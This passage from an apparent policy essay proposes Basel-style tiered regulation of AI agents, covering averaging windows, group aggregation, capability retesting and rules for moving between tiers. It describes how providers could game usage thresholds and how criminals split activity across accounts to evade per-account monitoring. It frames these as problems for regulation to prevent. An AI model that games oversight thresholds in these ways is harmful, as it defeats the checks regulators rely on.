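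In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed replacing many year-end figures with averages. Banks would average daily values for items they can easily adjust and already track, and monthly values for items that are burdensome to calculate or hard to manipulate. The proposal would also narrow the scoring bands so that capital requirements move in steps of 0.1 percentage points, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, crossing into the next band would require $1 billion in extra capital instead of $5 billion, so the bank would gain less by staying just below the threshold.

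An agent provider with 5.2 million outside actions a week could similarly lower its count by postponing some customers' jobs in the last week of each quarter. A rolling four-week average would leave no single date to prepare for, and it would take little extra work because the provider's software already counts actions. A three-month average would be harder to manipulate but slower to reflect growth. If use doubles every four months, it would be about 22% below current use, compared with about 8% for the four-week average.

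### Who measures, and when to test again

No single company has all the information needed to place an agent in the grid. An outside laboratory can supply the test result, and the provider can supply the number of actions from its telemetry. The company that uses the agent knows what permissions it has and whether staff actually approve its actions. The Basel Committee explains that banks supply the data for their own scores and national authorities validate them. Likewise, a regulator could have an auditor check the reports and then assign the agent to a cell, so that developers don't decide how dangerous their own products are.

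To stop providers from splitting their use among brands or subsidiaries, a regulator could add up all of a corporate group's agents, just as the Basel Committee scores a whole group as one bank. Criminals can also split their activity across accounts. If the monitoring system flags accounts that make more than 50 transfers a day, someone with 40 accounts can make 2,000 a day without being flagged. Providers can link accounts that share devices, payment details or destination accounts, but criminals using stolen identities will get around some of these checks. The limits on dangerous functions therefore shouldn't depend on how much any one account is used.

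Combining several agents should trigger a new capability test, as should a new model or a powerful new tool. In ExxonMobil's sensor-data system, each agent rated only C3, but together they could plan and carry out a whole repair, which made the system C4.

Zheng and colleagues say a company can raise or lower an agent's permitted autonomy without reassessing its capability. That is reasonable if the only change is who approves the agent's actions, but not if the agent also gets a browser. A useful test from Safin and Balta is whether a new tool expands what the agent can accomplish. Access to a bank account does, but a second calendar probably doesn't.

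Until the new result arrives, the agent should stay in its old row or move to the one that the developer's own tests suggest, whichever is stricter. If it automatically stayed in its old row, a developer could delay stricter safeguards by testing slowly.

### Moving to a lower tier

An agent should move to the right column of the grid as soon as its four-week average passes the limit, but moving back should take longer. Under the exit rule from the first payment example, it would move back only after six months below three million actions a week.

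The grid counts both approved and unapproved actions, because otherwise an approval requirement could cause its own removal. Suppose the grid counted only unapproved actions, and a provider had six million a week. Once the regulator required approval for two thirds of them, the count would fall to two million, and after six months the requirement would end. The provider would drop the approvals, the count would return to six million, and the cycle would start again.

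A fall in use shouldn't move an agent up to a row of the grid with lighter safeguards, because its dangerous abilities haven't changed. To move it there, the developer would have to switch to a less capable model, remove the ability, or show that targets have become harder to attack. If banks repair the flaws that the security agent exploits, for instance, its success rate might fall from 45% to 4%. An outside laboratory should confirm the new rate with attacks the developer hasn't seen.

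The Basel Committee also requires a bank's home supervisor to give a stronger justification for proposing a capital requirement below what the bank's score implies than for proposing one above it. This guards against supervisors favouring their own country's banks. An AI regulator could likewise require strong evidence from a developer that asks for lighter safeguards, and accept requests for stricter ones with little evidence.

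### Small providers

Most small providers would be in the top left cell, where their only duty is to report incidents. They would still need a test result to show that they belong there, but they could use the result for the model they build on. If a laboratory charges $300,000 to test a model and 600 companies build on it, the cost comes to $500 each. A company that adds powerful tools would have to pay for a further test of its own agent.

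Small providers can also report less often. The Basel Committee requires a bank to publish all its indicators only if its exposures exceed €200 billion or supervisors have added it to the sample. A provider with 5,000 outside actions a week could send one figure a year and report again within the year only if its weekly total passed, say, 50,000. That would give it time to set up monitoring before it reached the middle column.

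The maker of the security agent wouldn't be exempt for being small, because one of its 40 customers could do as much damage as a customer of a much larger company. It would have to vet its customers and pay for an outside audit before release. If it couldn't afford the audit and the agent would help banks find flaws before criminals did, a government could pay for the audit instead of waiving it.
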